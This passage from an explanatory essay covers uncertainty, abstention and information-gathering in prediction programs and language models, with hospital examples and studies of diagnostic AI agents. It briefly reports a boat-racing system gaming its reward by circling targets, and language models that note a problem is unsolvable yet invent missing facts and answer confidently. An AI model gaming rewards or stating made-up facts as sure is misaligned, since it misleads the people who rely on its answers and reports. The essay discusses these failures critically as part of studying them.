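The guarantee is an average in two ways. It averages over possible sets of calibration patients, and with 99 of them the true coverage of a particular cut-off typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. It also averages over new patients. The range could contain the true stay for 95% of the 80% of patients with complete records and for only 70% of the rest:

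0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90.

Zaffran, Dieuleveut and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Missing Values*, proved that the average coverage guarantee holds for almost any method of filling in missing inputs, whatever caused the gaps. But the ranges tended to be too narrow for some patterns of missing values. To correct this, they hide values in the calibration records to match the gaps in the new record, so that the model makes its calibration errors with equally little information. Fan, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-Conditional Conformal Prediction*, use reweighting to guarantee coverage for each pattern under general causes of missing data, with narrower ranges than standard methods that also offer this guarantee. *Beyond Imputation* (2026) guarantees coverage among all patients who lack a given input, such as potassium, whatever else is missing, so 20 inputs need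 only 20 guarantees instead of one for every pattern.

### When to ask the consultant

So far the hospital's program has had to treat or not treat. Suppose it can also pass the case to a consultant who is always right and whose time costs 0.3. The consultant treats infected patients, at a loss of 1, and sends the others home at no further loss. The expected losses are:

- Withholding treatment: 10*p*
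- Treating: 1
- Deferring to the consultant: 0.3 + 1 × *p* + 0 × (1 − *p*) = 0.3 + *p*

Deferring is better than withholding when 0.3 + *p* is less than 10*p*, that is, when *p* is greater than 0.3/9 ≈ 0.033. It is better than treating when 0.3 + *p* is less than 1, that is, when *p* is less than 0.7. The program should therefore withhold when *p* is below 0.033, treat when it is above 0.7 and defer in between.

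| *p* | Withhold | Treat | Defer | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.32 | Withhold |
| 0.20 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | Defer |
| 0.80 | 8 | 1 | 1.10 | Treat |

The range of risks that justify deferring is lopsided because the losses are unequal. A missed infection carries such a large loss that a 4% risk already justifies a second opinion. If the loss assigned to the consultant's time were 0.9, the limits would meet at 0.1 and deferring would never be worthwhile.

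Real consultants also make mistakes. If a consultant misses 10% of infections, the expected loss for an infected patient rises by 0.1 × 10 for the missed infections and falls by 0.1 × 1 for the treatments not given, so the expected loss from deferring is 0.3 + 1.9*p*. The upper limit for deferring drops from 0.7 to about 0.37, because a patient who is probably infected is better off with immediate treatment than with a 10% chance of being sent home.

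These choices rely on calibrated risk estimates. In the earlier table, 600 patients with a stated risk of 0.05 had a true risk of 0.12, and the program would still defer them to the consultant. But if it stated a risk of 0.02 for a patient whose true risk was 0.12, it would not defer, and the expected loss would be 1.2 instead of 0.42.

### Language models that guess

A language model has a wider choice of outputs than the hospital's program. It can answer, hedge, ask for missing details or abstain by replying "I don't know". It can also phrase the same answer in many ways, which makes its uncertainty harder to measure. If a model gives "Paris" half its probability and "It's Paris" the other half, it looks uncertain even though both phrasings mean the same thing.

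*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures a model's uncertainty over the meanings of its answers. The method samples several answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy of the groups, −Σ *s* log₂ *s*, where *s* is the share of answers in each group. If ten answers all agree, the entropy is 0. If they split into groups of seven, two and one, it is about 1.16 bits, and the answer is more likely to be wrong. The method targets *confabulations*, false answers that are also arbitrary and so tend to change between samples. It can't detect a falsehood that the model learned firmly, because the model will repeat it in every sample.

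Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models answer even when their samples disagree because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining.

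Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. With 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*L* for a wrong one, a model that is right with probability *p* expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*,

which is positive when *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*). With a penalty of 3, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure; with a penalty of 9, more than 90%. This is the hospital's threshold rule with points in place of losses.

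Kalai and colleagues also explain that models guess wrong when a fact, such as a stranger's birthday, can't be inferred from other examples. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training data contain no errors. They think a finished system can avoid such errors by abstaining. The diagonal argument likewise applies only to models that must answer.

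Their account of incentives is plausible, but showing that a score rewards guessing doesn't show that it caused models to guess. They tested part of the account in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), with 4,326 factual questions and four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the questions stated a reward for abstaining, the models abstained more as the reward rose. But at rewards equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at the first setting, and fewer than 90% at the second.

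Kalai and colleagues then had each model answer twice and abstain if the answers were inconsistent. Under ordinary scoring this cut errors but lowered accuracy, so a developer chasing accuracy would reject it. With the scoring stated in the question, it improved the results of all four models at every penalty. (At a penalty of zero, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

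Smaller models follow such instructions less well. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and found that an extra line in the prompt could make them abstain more often without making them respond to the stated threshold. A higher abstention rate may therefore just reflect a general shift towards abstaining, whatever the threshold.

### Questions with something missing

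Stating the penalty helps when a question has an answer the model may not know, but some questions can't be answered without more information. In a typical example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), an owner gives a dog's prescription in milligrams per kilogram and asks how much to give the dog, without mentioning its weight.

Kirichenko and colleagues assembled 20 data sets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. The questions lacked context, had an unclear intent, rested on a false premise, had no known answer, depended on personal opinion or concerned events after a model's training. For several sets, the researchers deleted everything before the final question from ordinary mathematics and science problems. They measured how often 20 models abstained when they should have, counting a request for clarification or a clear caveat as abstention.

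Abstention ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions with missing context. Increasing the size of a Llama model from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics. Giving one of them more room to reason raised its accuracy, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The models often expressed doubt while reasoning, then invented the missing facts and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

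This suggests that the models often have the information they need to abstain but learn in training not to use it. A prompt describing when to abstain helped, which supports the same conclusion. The scores are somewhat uncertain because the responses were judged by another language model, which agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

### What has changed in 2026

The models in *AbstentionBench* date from the time of GPT-4o and o1, and newer ones do much better on at least one part of the problem. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test launched in October 2026 by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable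 5.1 with 46. Earlier in the year, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led the previous version with 33. The new version omits questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is probably larger than the 21-point difference between the two leading scores.

The test also reports a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't right. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and its net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its answers are wrong. That makes its hallucination rate roughly two-thirds. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%, which together with its score implies about 59% right, 5% wrong and the remaining 36% mostly unanswered. Carbon leads the ranking because it gives far fewer wrong answers, although it also gives fewer right ones. If each wrong answer lost 9 points instead of 1, the same responses would score about 18 for Carbon and −130 for Fable,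 though either model might answer differently if the question stated that penalty.

A low hallucination rate is not enough by itself, because a model can easily achieve one by hardly ever answering. In a 2026 snapshot of the older version, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1%, in a model with about a billion parameters.

Whether a method of abstaining is worthwhile also depends on how much a right answer is worth. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered every question in one set and got 41.0% wrong. With a self-questioning procedure before answering, it attempted 85.0% and got 29.7% of all the questions wrong. The procedure reduced right answers by 3.7 percentage points and wrong answers by 11.3, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a third as much harm as a right one does good.

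There is less sign of progress on questions with missing information, and less evidence about the newest models. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from clinical multiple-choice questions and offered "insufficient information" as a choice. The best model, GPT-4o, chose it 38.2% of the time, while GPT-5 had the highest hallucination rate, 80.8%. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models gave 471 answers to questions that lacked a key detail, and 52.0% were wrong. Only 5.7% of those answers began by stating an assumption or noting what was missing. Hedging was a poor guide to whether an answer was correct. Across the whole test, 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of the others.

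Some 2026 systems abstain often and rarely answer wrongly when asked about facts they may not have learned, so the claim in *AbstentionBench* that abstention was unsolved for leading models needs updating for such questions. A hospital would still be unwise to rely on a language model to detect that a patient's record lacks the decisive test.

### Where the estimates break

Every method here uses past cases to estimate how reliable a prediction is, so a change in conditions can invalidate both the prediction and its stated uncertainty. Suppose an outbreak triples the odds of infection for every type of patient. Someone whose risk used to be 0.05 now has a risk of 0.136, but the program still reports 0.05 and withholds treatment. The expected loss is then 1.36, compared with 1 for treating. The five networks in the ensemble can still all give 0.05, because none was trained on data from an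 outbreak. The conformal guarantee no longer holds either, because the new patients are not exchangeable with the earlier 99.

Staff can detect this by comparing recent predictions with recent results, and correct it by recalibrating. But they will always be somewhat late, and treated patients may have no results to compare.

A possibility that the program doesn't represent is harder to detect. Like the program that considered only two infection rates, one that lists 50 diseases has to divide 100% of the probability among them, even when the patient has a 51st. It may spread the probability thinly over many diseases, which would be a useful warning, or put 98% on the listed disease that looks most similar. Adding more networks trained on the same list wouldn't enable the program to name the missing disease.

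A method that Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953 gives a rough estimate of how often this will happen. The chance that the next case is of a kind not yet seen is about equal to the share of past cases that are the only one of their kind. (Kalai and colleagues' argument about birthdays builds on the same idea.) If 12 of the hospital's last 1,000 patients had a diagnosis that no other patient in the group had, the next patient has about a 1.2% chance of a diagnosis new to the records. The estimate assumes that patients keep coming from the same population, so it can't be used to foresee an epidemic. It can help the hospital decide how many consultants to keep on call, but it can't help decide which patient to send to them or estimate how much harm a wrong treatment would do.

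## Choosing which data to collect next

When a patient's record leaves a decision in doubt, the hospital can often order another test first. The classic account of what such a test is worth is Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966). The *value of information* is the fall in expected loss from seeing a piece of data before deciding:

value = (lowest expected loss without the data) − (lowest expected loss after each possible result, averaged over the results).

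Suppose 1,000 patients each have an infection risk of 0.2, and a blood test catches 90% of infections and clears 80% of healthy patients.

| Result | Infected | Not infected | Risk after the result | Best action | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 180 | 160 | 0.53 | Treat | 340 |
| Negative | 20 | 640 | 0.03 | Withhold | 200 |

Without the test, the best policy is to treat everyone at a loss of 1 each, since withholding would cost 2. With the test, the loss is 540/1,000, or 0.54 per patient. The test is therefore worth up to 0.46, and the hospital should order it at any lower price. A perfect test would leave only the cost of treating the 200 infected patients, 0.2 per patient, so no information about infection can be worth more than 0.8 here. (The consultant in the earlier example was in effect a perfect test at a price of 0.3.)

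The same test is worth nothing for a patient with a risk of 0.01. A positive result raises the risk to only 0.043, below the treatment threshold of 0.1, so the program withholds treatment whatever the result. The test is also worthless at a risk of 0.6, because even a negative result lowers the risk only to 0.16 and the program treats anyway. The test can change the decision only when the starting risk is between about 0.024 and 0.47.

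This calculation is the most direct answer to the objection that an algorithm needs complete data. Data is needed only if it could change the decision and costs less than the change would save, so a record with hundreds of blanks may already contain enough. The calculation requires the patient's current risk and the test's error rates, and it goes wrong if they are wrong. It also uses only average losses. The method in *Information Value Theory* and the example above suits a hospital that sees thousands of patients. For people who care about risk as well as averages, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes two other measures, the expected gain in utility and the most that the person should pay for the data.

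### Information gain is a different quantity

Researchers often want data without having any particular decision in mind. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, proposed a measure for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". It uses Shannon's entropy *H*, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. If θ is the unknown quantity and *y* is the result of the experiment, the *expected information gain* is

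*H*(θ) − average of *H*(θ | *y*),

the uncertainty about θ beforehand minus the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. Swapping the two quantities gives the same number, *H*(*y*) − average of *H*(*y* | θ), and this version is often easier to calculate.

The two measures can rank the same test very differently:

| Risk before the test | Loss without the test | Loss with the test | Value of the test | Information gain (bits) |
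|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.39 |

The test provides the most information about patients with a risk of 0.6, but it is useless for them because the hospital would treat them whatever the result. A program that chose tests by information gain would spend the hospital's budget on these patients. Information gain makes more sense when nobody knows yet how the results will be used, or when the only decision is which answer to give.

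### One loop, several uses

A program that collects its own data starts with a model of what it knows. It scores each query it could make, makes the one with the best score relative to the resources required, and updates the model with the answer. It repeats these steps until no remaining query is worth the resources.

In *active learning*, the queries are requests for the correct answer to a training example. Suppose an infection occurs exactly when a blood marker exceeds some unknown level, and a hospital has 1,000 stored samples sorted by marker but can afford few confirmatory tests. Testing the middle sample shows which half contains the cut-off, and repeating this on the remaining half determines the answer for all 1,000 samples within ten tests. Testing ten samples chosen at random would leave the answer unknown for about 170 samples on average. Real infections don't follow such a clean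 rule, so the savings are usually much smaller.

A simple rule is to test the cases whose predicted probability is nearest to 0.5, but this can waste tests on cases whose outcomes are merely noisy. The five networks in the earlier ensemble agreed on a risk of 0.15 for one patient and disagreed about another whose average predicted risk was also 0.15. The rule would rank these patients equally, but the second patient's result is expected to give 0.14 bits of information about which network is right, while the first patient's would give none.

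*Active feature acquisition* obtains a missing input for the case at hand, such as a scan for one patient. Researchers often treat it as a Markov decision process, in which the state is everything on record so far and the actions are to order another test or to stop and give a diagnosis. *SCOPE-AD* (2026) uses this approach to tell apart normal cognition, mild impairment and Alzheimer's disease. Its planner accounts for the order of these stages and the cost of each test. The system scored 77.7% on a measure that gives the three stages equal weight, while spending an average of $50.46 on tests. *ActiveMedAgent* (2026) also chooses from a fixed set of evidence types, partly because clinicians find it harder to audit a system that can request anything in free text.

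*Bayesian experimental design* applies the loop to whole experiments. The query might be a dose, a temperature or a survey question, and the score is usually expected information gain.

### When looking one step ahead is not enough

All of these loops are simplest when they score only the next query. For the patient with a risk of 0.01, this means rejecting the blood test at any price, which can be a mistake.

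Take 100,000 such patients, of whom 1,000 are infected. If the hospital tests everyone, 20,700 test positive, and their risk of infection rises to 0.043. A second test is worth ordering for them because another positive raises the risk to 0.17, above the threshold. Of the 4,770 patients who test positive twice, 810 are infected. Treating all 4,770 costs 4,770, while leaving them untreated would cost 8,100. The plan therefore saves 3,330 before testing costs. It takes 120,700 tests, so it pays off if each test costs less than about 0.028. The first test is valuable only because it shows who should have the second.

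The calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. If something in a healthy patient's blood always triggers a false positive, repeating the test gives no new information, and the hospital would need a different kind of test.

Planning every step exactly soon becomes impractical as the number of tests grows. With 20 yes-or-no tests, each of which may be positive, negative or not yet done, a patient's record can be in 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, states, and a complete plan needs an action for every one. With 50 tests, the number is about 7 × 10^23. Better algorithms can skip many of these states, but Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest proved in 1976 that the problem is NP-hard even in the simpler case of identifying an unknown item with the fewest noise-free yes-or-no tests on average.

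Looking one step ahead often works well anyway. Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause showed in 2011 that it achieves at least 63% as much as the best plan with the same number of queries, as long as more data never hurts and a query never becomes more valuable as other results come in. The repeated blood test violates the second condition, since its value rises from 0 to 0.16 after a positive result. For such cases, developers can have the program look a few steps ahead or train it on many simulated patients, so that it learns which early tests tend to help later.

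### Twenty questions with a language model

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, used expected information gain to choose a language model's questions. Their main test was the game Twenty Questions, in which the player has to identify a hidden animal, celebrity or object. The method repeats these steps:

1. The model lists a varied set of candidates. It checks each against all the answers so far, discards those that don't fit and treats the rest as equally likely.
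2. The model proposes several questions.
3. For each question and each candidate, the program obtains the model's probability of a "yes" and uses these to calculate the expected information gain.
4. The program asks the question with the highest gain and records the answer.

In an illustration with made-up numbers, the hidden person is a man born in the 20th century. The answer to "Is this person European?" has an entropy of 0.97 bits, because the question splits the candidates almost evenly. Only 0.17 bits would remain if the person's identity were known, so asking the question gains 0.80 bits. The answer to "Does this person prefer thrash metal over death metal?" has a similar entropy, 0.89 bits. But hardly anyone knows the musical tastes of Barack Obama or Steve Irwin in such detail, so 0.88 bits would remain even if the person's identity were known, and asking gains only 0.01 bits.

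Choudhury and colleagues tested six models on 100 hidden items of each kind. Their method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over prompting the model to ask informative questions. GPT-4o improved from 45% to 93% on animals and from 34% to 64% on objects. Showing a model the candidate questions and telling it to pick the most informative one worked much less well than calculating the gain, which suggests that the models had useful knowledge but were poor at using it to choose questions.

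In a second experiment, the program could ask a simulated user five questions to learn their taste in films. The improvement was smaller than in the first, and choosing questions only by how uncertain their answers were did no better than ordinary prompting. In both experiments, a language model also answered the questions. Choudhury and colleagues found that the method still helped when different models asked and answered the questions, but people may be less consistent than either model. The six models tested are also old by 2026 standards, and newer ones may benefit less from the method.

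### Diagnosis with a price on every test

In medical diagnosis, collecting data also costs money. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into interactive exercises. Each begins with two or three sentences about a patient. The participant can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A "gatekeeper", a language model with the full case file, reveals only what the participant asks for, and another language model judges the final diagnosis. A visit costs $300 however many questions the participant asks, and test prices come mainly from the published price list of a large American health system.

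Nori and colleagues' system, MAI-DxO, has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of possible diseases, the second picks tests that would distinguish them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth watches costs, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency.

| Player | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
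| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, on a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The budgeted version matched o3 at less than a third of the price. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and confirmed the answer with a blood test, for a total of $795. Nori and colleagues also compared ordering tests in batches with ordering them one at a time. Accuracy on the 56 newest cases was 83.9% either way, but ordering tests one at a time cost $3,991 instead of $5,084, because each result could make a later test unnecessary.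 Real hospitals would have to weigh this saving against extra needles and waiting.

There is more reason for caution about the physicians' score. The 21 physicians had a median of 12 years' experience; 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They typed their requests into a chat window and could not use search engines or other online medical sources, because the cases are on the internet. They spent an average of 11.8 minutes per case. The journal chooses these cases because they are hard, and a family doctor would normally send such patients to a specialist. The physicians saw only the 56 newest cases, while the table gives the AI systems' results on all 304. This difference doesn't explain the gap, because the AI systems did better on the newest cases.

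King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, announced that MAI-DxO was correct in up to 85% of cases, "more than four times" the physicians' rate, and was also more cost-effective. The most accurate version cost more than twice as much per case as the physicians did. The budgeted version was cheaper than the physicians and about four times as accurate, so the claim is fair for this test. But a reader could easily assume that a single version achieved both the highest accuracy and the lowest cost.

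None of the 304 patients was healthy, so nobody knows how often the system would pursue a rare disease in someone with a cold. The gatekeeper also invents results for tests that the original doctors never ordered. Nori and colleagues at first had it reply "Not Available", but players could tell from this that they were on the wrong track. Physicians reviewed 508 of its replies, real and invented, and found none that revealed the diagnosis. Even so, a model with access to the diagnosis may produce unusually clear results. In one of the study's published transcripts, the gatekeeper invented both the blood result that ruled out the leading hypothesis and the biopsy result that supported the next one.

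### Hospital records and real patients

More recent studies use records of ordinary hospital patients. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) describes MIRA, which questions a simulated patient and chooses from more than 85,000 options for tests and treatments in a copy of a hospital's computer system. MIRA correctly diagnosed 88.9% of 574 emergency cases, all with one of eight diseases. On 311 of the cases, it scored 87.8%, compared with 78.1% for four board-certified physicians working under the same conditions and 71.1% for a group of mostly junior doctors. It did worst on pneumonia, at 72.4%. Ferber and colleagues judged accuracy against the discharge diagnosis, which they note can misrepresent performance when the record leaves out what doctors saw at the time.

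Records are also limited as a way to evaluate data collection, because they contain only the results of tests that doctors ordered. *Safe to Stop?* (2026) uses records of 1,834 emergency visits for abdominal pain. If a program orders a test that the patient never had, it is told that no result was recorded and still pays for the test. This avoids inventing results, but it can penalize a good choice. The paper therefore describes its benchmark as a log of past cases, not a causal simulator of what would have happened under other testing decisions.

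How much accuracy to give up for cheaper testing depends on the harm a wrong diagnosis would cause. On one difficult private data set, the system in *CDPR* (2026) was right 30.06% of the time and spent an average of $16.58 on tests, while a larger rival was right 34.24% of the time and spent $263.17. *CDPR* presents the cheaper system's trade-off as more relevant to real clinics. But the rival's extra spending comes to about $5,900 for each additional correct diagnosis, which would be well worth paying to avoid leaving a cancer untreated, though not to identify a cold.

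Other systems have raised accuracy while lowering costs. *GraphDx* (2026) stores links between diseases, findings and test prices in an explicit diagram. It uses fixed rules to score the evidence and plan tests, while language models handle the conversation. Its developers report that success rates rose from 50–68% to 79–93% and test costs fell by 20–54%, across two data sets and three language models. This is more evidence that language models benefit when a separate procedure weighs the evidence.

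The strongest evidence from actual patients is about choosing which questions to ask, rather than which tests to order. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with Google's AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE keeps a list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, and uses it to choose what to ask next. A physician watched every chat and never had to stop one. The eventual diagnosis was on AMIE's list in 90% of cases and among its top three in 75%.

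Independent reviewers rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses about as highly as those of the patients' own doctors, but rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had received AMIE's transcript and suggested diagnoses before the visit, so the comparison doesn't show how either would have done alone. The study also had no control group and left out emergencies, mental health problems and anyone without a computer. It shows that a supervised program can collect a useful history from patients with fairly straightforward problems. It doesn't test whether the program would spend money on tests wisely, and the lower ratings for cost-effectiveness are a reason to doubt that it would.

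### Closed-loop laboratories

In a closed-loop laboratory, a program chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the program updates its model with the results before choosing the next one. *A mobile robotic chemist* (2020), by Benjamin Burger and colleagues, describes a well-known example. A robot moved around an ordinary laboratory at the University of Liverpool, making mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. It ran 688 experiments in eight days while varying ten quantities, and found a mixture about six times as active as the one it started with. Testing every combination of just five levels of each quantity would have taken nearly 10 million experiments.

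The program in Liverpool was searching for a good mixture, not a full account of how the ingredients interact. Searches of this kind, known as Bayesian optimisation, usually score each possible experiment by how likely it is to beat the best result so far, and raise the score when the outcome is more uncertain. They can therefore skip most possible mixtures, for the same reason that the hospital can skip tests that won't change a treatment.

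In 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they described as new, in 17 days. Its software chose the recipes and used X-ray measurements to decide whether each attempt had worked. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data in 2024 and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the successes were probably known compounds in which certain atoms are arranged at random, whereas the predictions had assumed a regular arrangement. The laboratory could have kept running experiments without correcting this, because its software was comparing the measurements with an incomplete list of possibilities.

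### How the choice of data goes wrong

The same failure can occur wherever a program uses its model to choose queries, because a possibility that the model excludes adds nothing to the estimated value of any query. Choudhury and colleagues found that language models tend to settle too early on a few candidates, including some that earlier answers have ruled out. When they removed the step that discards the ruled-out candidates, GPT-4o's success rate on animals fell from 93% to 25%. Choosing questions by careful calculation from bad beliefs therefore worked worse than choosing them without calculation, which succeeded 45% of the time.

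An error can also prevent the collection of data that would reveal it, as it did for the lender that never made a trial loan. If the hospital's program puts a group's infection risk at 0.6 when it is really 0.05, it calculates that the blood test has no value and treats everyone, at a loss of 1 per patient. If it used the correct risk and the test, the loss would be about 0.29 per patient. Testing a few patients at random would reveal the mistake.

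Selection can make the collected data unrepresentative even if the model is good. Suppose 800 patients have a 5% risk of infection and 200 have a 50% risk, so that 140 of the 1,000 are infected. An active learner with money for 100 confirmatory tests spends 80 on the higher-risk group, whose results are more uncertain, and finds 40 infections. It spends the other 20 on the lower-risk group and finds 1. Treating those 100 results as a random sample would put the infection rate at 41% instead of 14%. If the program chose patients at random within each group, inverse-probability weighting corrects this, as it did for the missing marker results. Sebastian Farquhar, Yarin Gal and Tom Rainforth reported in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (2021) that the bias can help large networks trained on little data, because it partly offsets their tendency to fit the training examples too closely.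 A hospital that wants to reuse the results to estimate infection rates still needs to know how the program chose which patients to test.

Some data can't be collected in time, or at all. A blood culture that takes two days can't help with a decision that has to be made tonight, and no test shows how a treated patient would have fared without treatment. Other data can be collected, but collecting them would do more harm than good. Suppose a patient's risk is still 0.12 after every reasonable test, and only an operation would settle the question. If a course of treatment counts as a loss of 1, and the operation does twice as much harm, the operation is a loss of 2. Certainty would reduce the expected loss by at most 0.88, so the program should treat without operating, even though 88 of every 100 such patients won't have needed the drug.

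## Instructions and goals that leave things out

Ordering another test can fill a gap in a patient's record, but instructions have gaps too. Suppose a hospital manager tells an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by operating other software) to book follow-up appointments for last week's infection patients. Her request is incomplete in three ways:

- *A missing fact.* She didn't say on which days the clinic is open, and the agent can't book anything without knowing.
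- *Several readings.* "Last week's patients" could be those who arrived last week or those who went home.
- *An omitted concern.* The agent could fill every free slot for a month and leave none for urgent cases. The manager would object, but it never occurred to her to forbid it.

One version of the objection to AI is that a system can't define its task precisely if the request doesn't. But these gaps need different remedies. The agent can look up the opening days and ask which patients she means. The omitted concern is harder, because the agent has to notice that empty slots matter before it can ask about them. This is a practical case of what Jaeger and colleagues call relevance realization.

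### Contracts between people

People who hire other people have the same difficulty. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, with a contract. An ideal contract would state what the hired person receives for every action in every possible situation. Economists and legal scholars have long recognised that such a contract is usually impossible to write. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" leaves out what should happen if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

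Some of the reasons contracts are incomplete also apply to AI. People drafting a contract can't think of every situation, and AI designers fail to foresee side effects. Drafting more clauses takes time and money, as does engineering a more detailed reward. Just as a contract term is useless if no court could verify it, a goal is useless as a reward if nobody knows how to train a system on it. People also leave gaps in contracts on purpose, because they expect to know more later and can renegotiate, or because a court can fill the gap if a dispute arises.

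Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give an example of a bad reward from a boat-racing game, in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system scored highly by circling a few targets and never finished the race. The two conclude that such errors are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". This supports the premise that instructions are incomplete. But people carry out incomplete instructions every day, which undermines the conclusion that machines therefore can't carry them out.

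They can do so because laws and customs supply terms that nobody wrote down, so a grocer doesn't need a clause against rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed that researchers build AI that can fill gaps from the same sources. Language models now do this to some extent, because they have learned a great deal about customs from text. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models inferred 41.1% of the requirements that a prompt left out. But prompts with gaps were twice as likely to produce worse results after a change of model or wording, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20%. Listing every requirement did not consistently help, because models have a limited ability to follow instructions and because requirements can conflict.

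Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that the comparison with contracts is weak in one respect. A human contractor has their own interests, whereas designers choose an AI system's goal and can in principle make it match theirs. But once a system pursues a reward that differs from what its designers intended, it and its designers can work against each other much as a contractor and an employer might.

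In *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher LaCroix (2022) argues that conflicts of this kind are mainly problems of unequal information. For example, a mechanic knows which repairs a car needs, but the owner can't tell. He infers that aligning a machine's goals with people's in complex cases requires language, because nothing else can convey such complex information. Even if he is right, language may not be enough. Chatbots have had it for years, but they also need to use it to find out what people want.

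### When a question is worth asking

An agent can have a precise rule for handling a request with two readings even if it doesn't know which is right, just as it can for a patient who may or may not have an infection. Suppose it gives one reading of "last week's patients" a probability of 0.7 and the other 0.3. Booking the wrong patients has a loss of 5, and interrupting the manager with a question has a loss of 1. The best guess is the likelier reading, which is wrong 30% of the time, so guessing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The agent should ask, because 1 is less than 1.5.

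In general, if *p* is the probability of the likelier reading, *L* the loss from a wrong guess and *c* the cost of a question, asking is better when

(1 − *p*) × *L* > *c*.

This is the value-of-information calculation with the user in place of the blood test. Here the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1/5, or 20%. The answer changes with the user and with how easily someone can undo the action:

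| Situation | Loss from a wrong guess | Cost of a question | Expected loss from guessing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | Ask |
| Impatient user | 5 | 2 | 1.5 | Guess |
| Impatient user, irreversible action | 50 | 2 | 15 | Ask |

With an irreversible action that costs 50 if wrong, the agent should interrupt even an impatient user unless it is at least 96% sure.

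The agent may also have a cautious option that is better than both guessing and asking. Suppose the manager says "clear out last year's files", which probably means deleting them (probability 0.7) but may mean archiving them (0.3). Deleting files she wanted to keep causes a loss of 50, so deletion has an expected loss of 15. Archiving files she wanted to delete causes a loss of only 1, because she can still delete them later. Archiving therefore has an expected loss of 0.7, which is less than the loss from asking.

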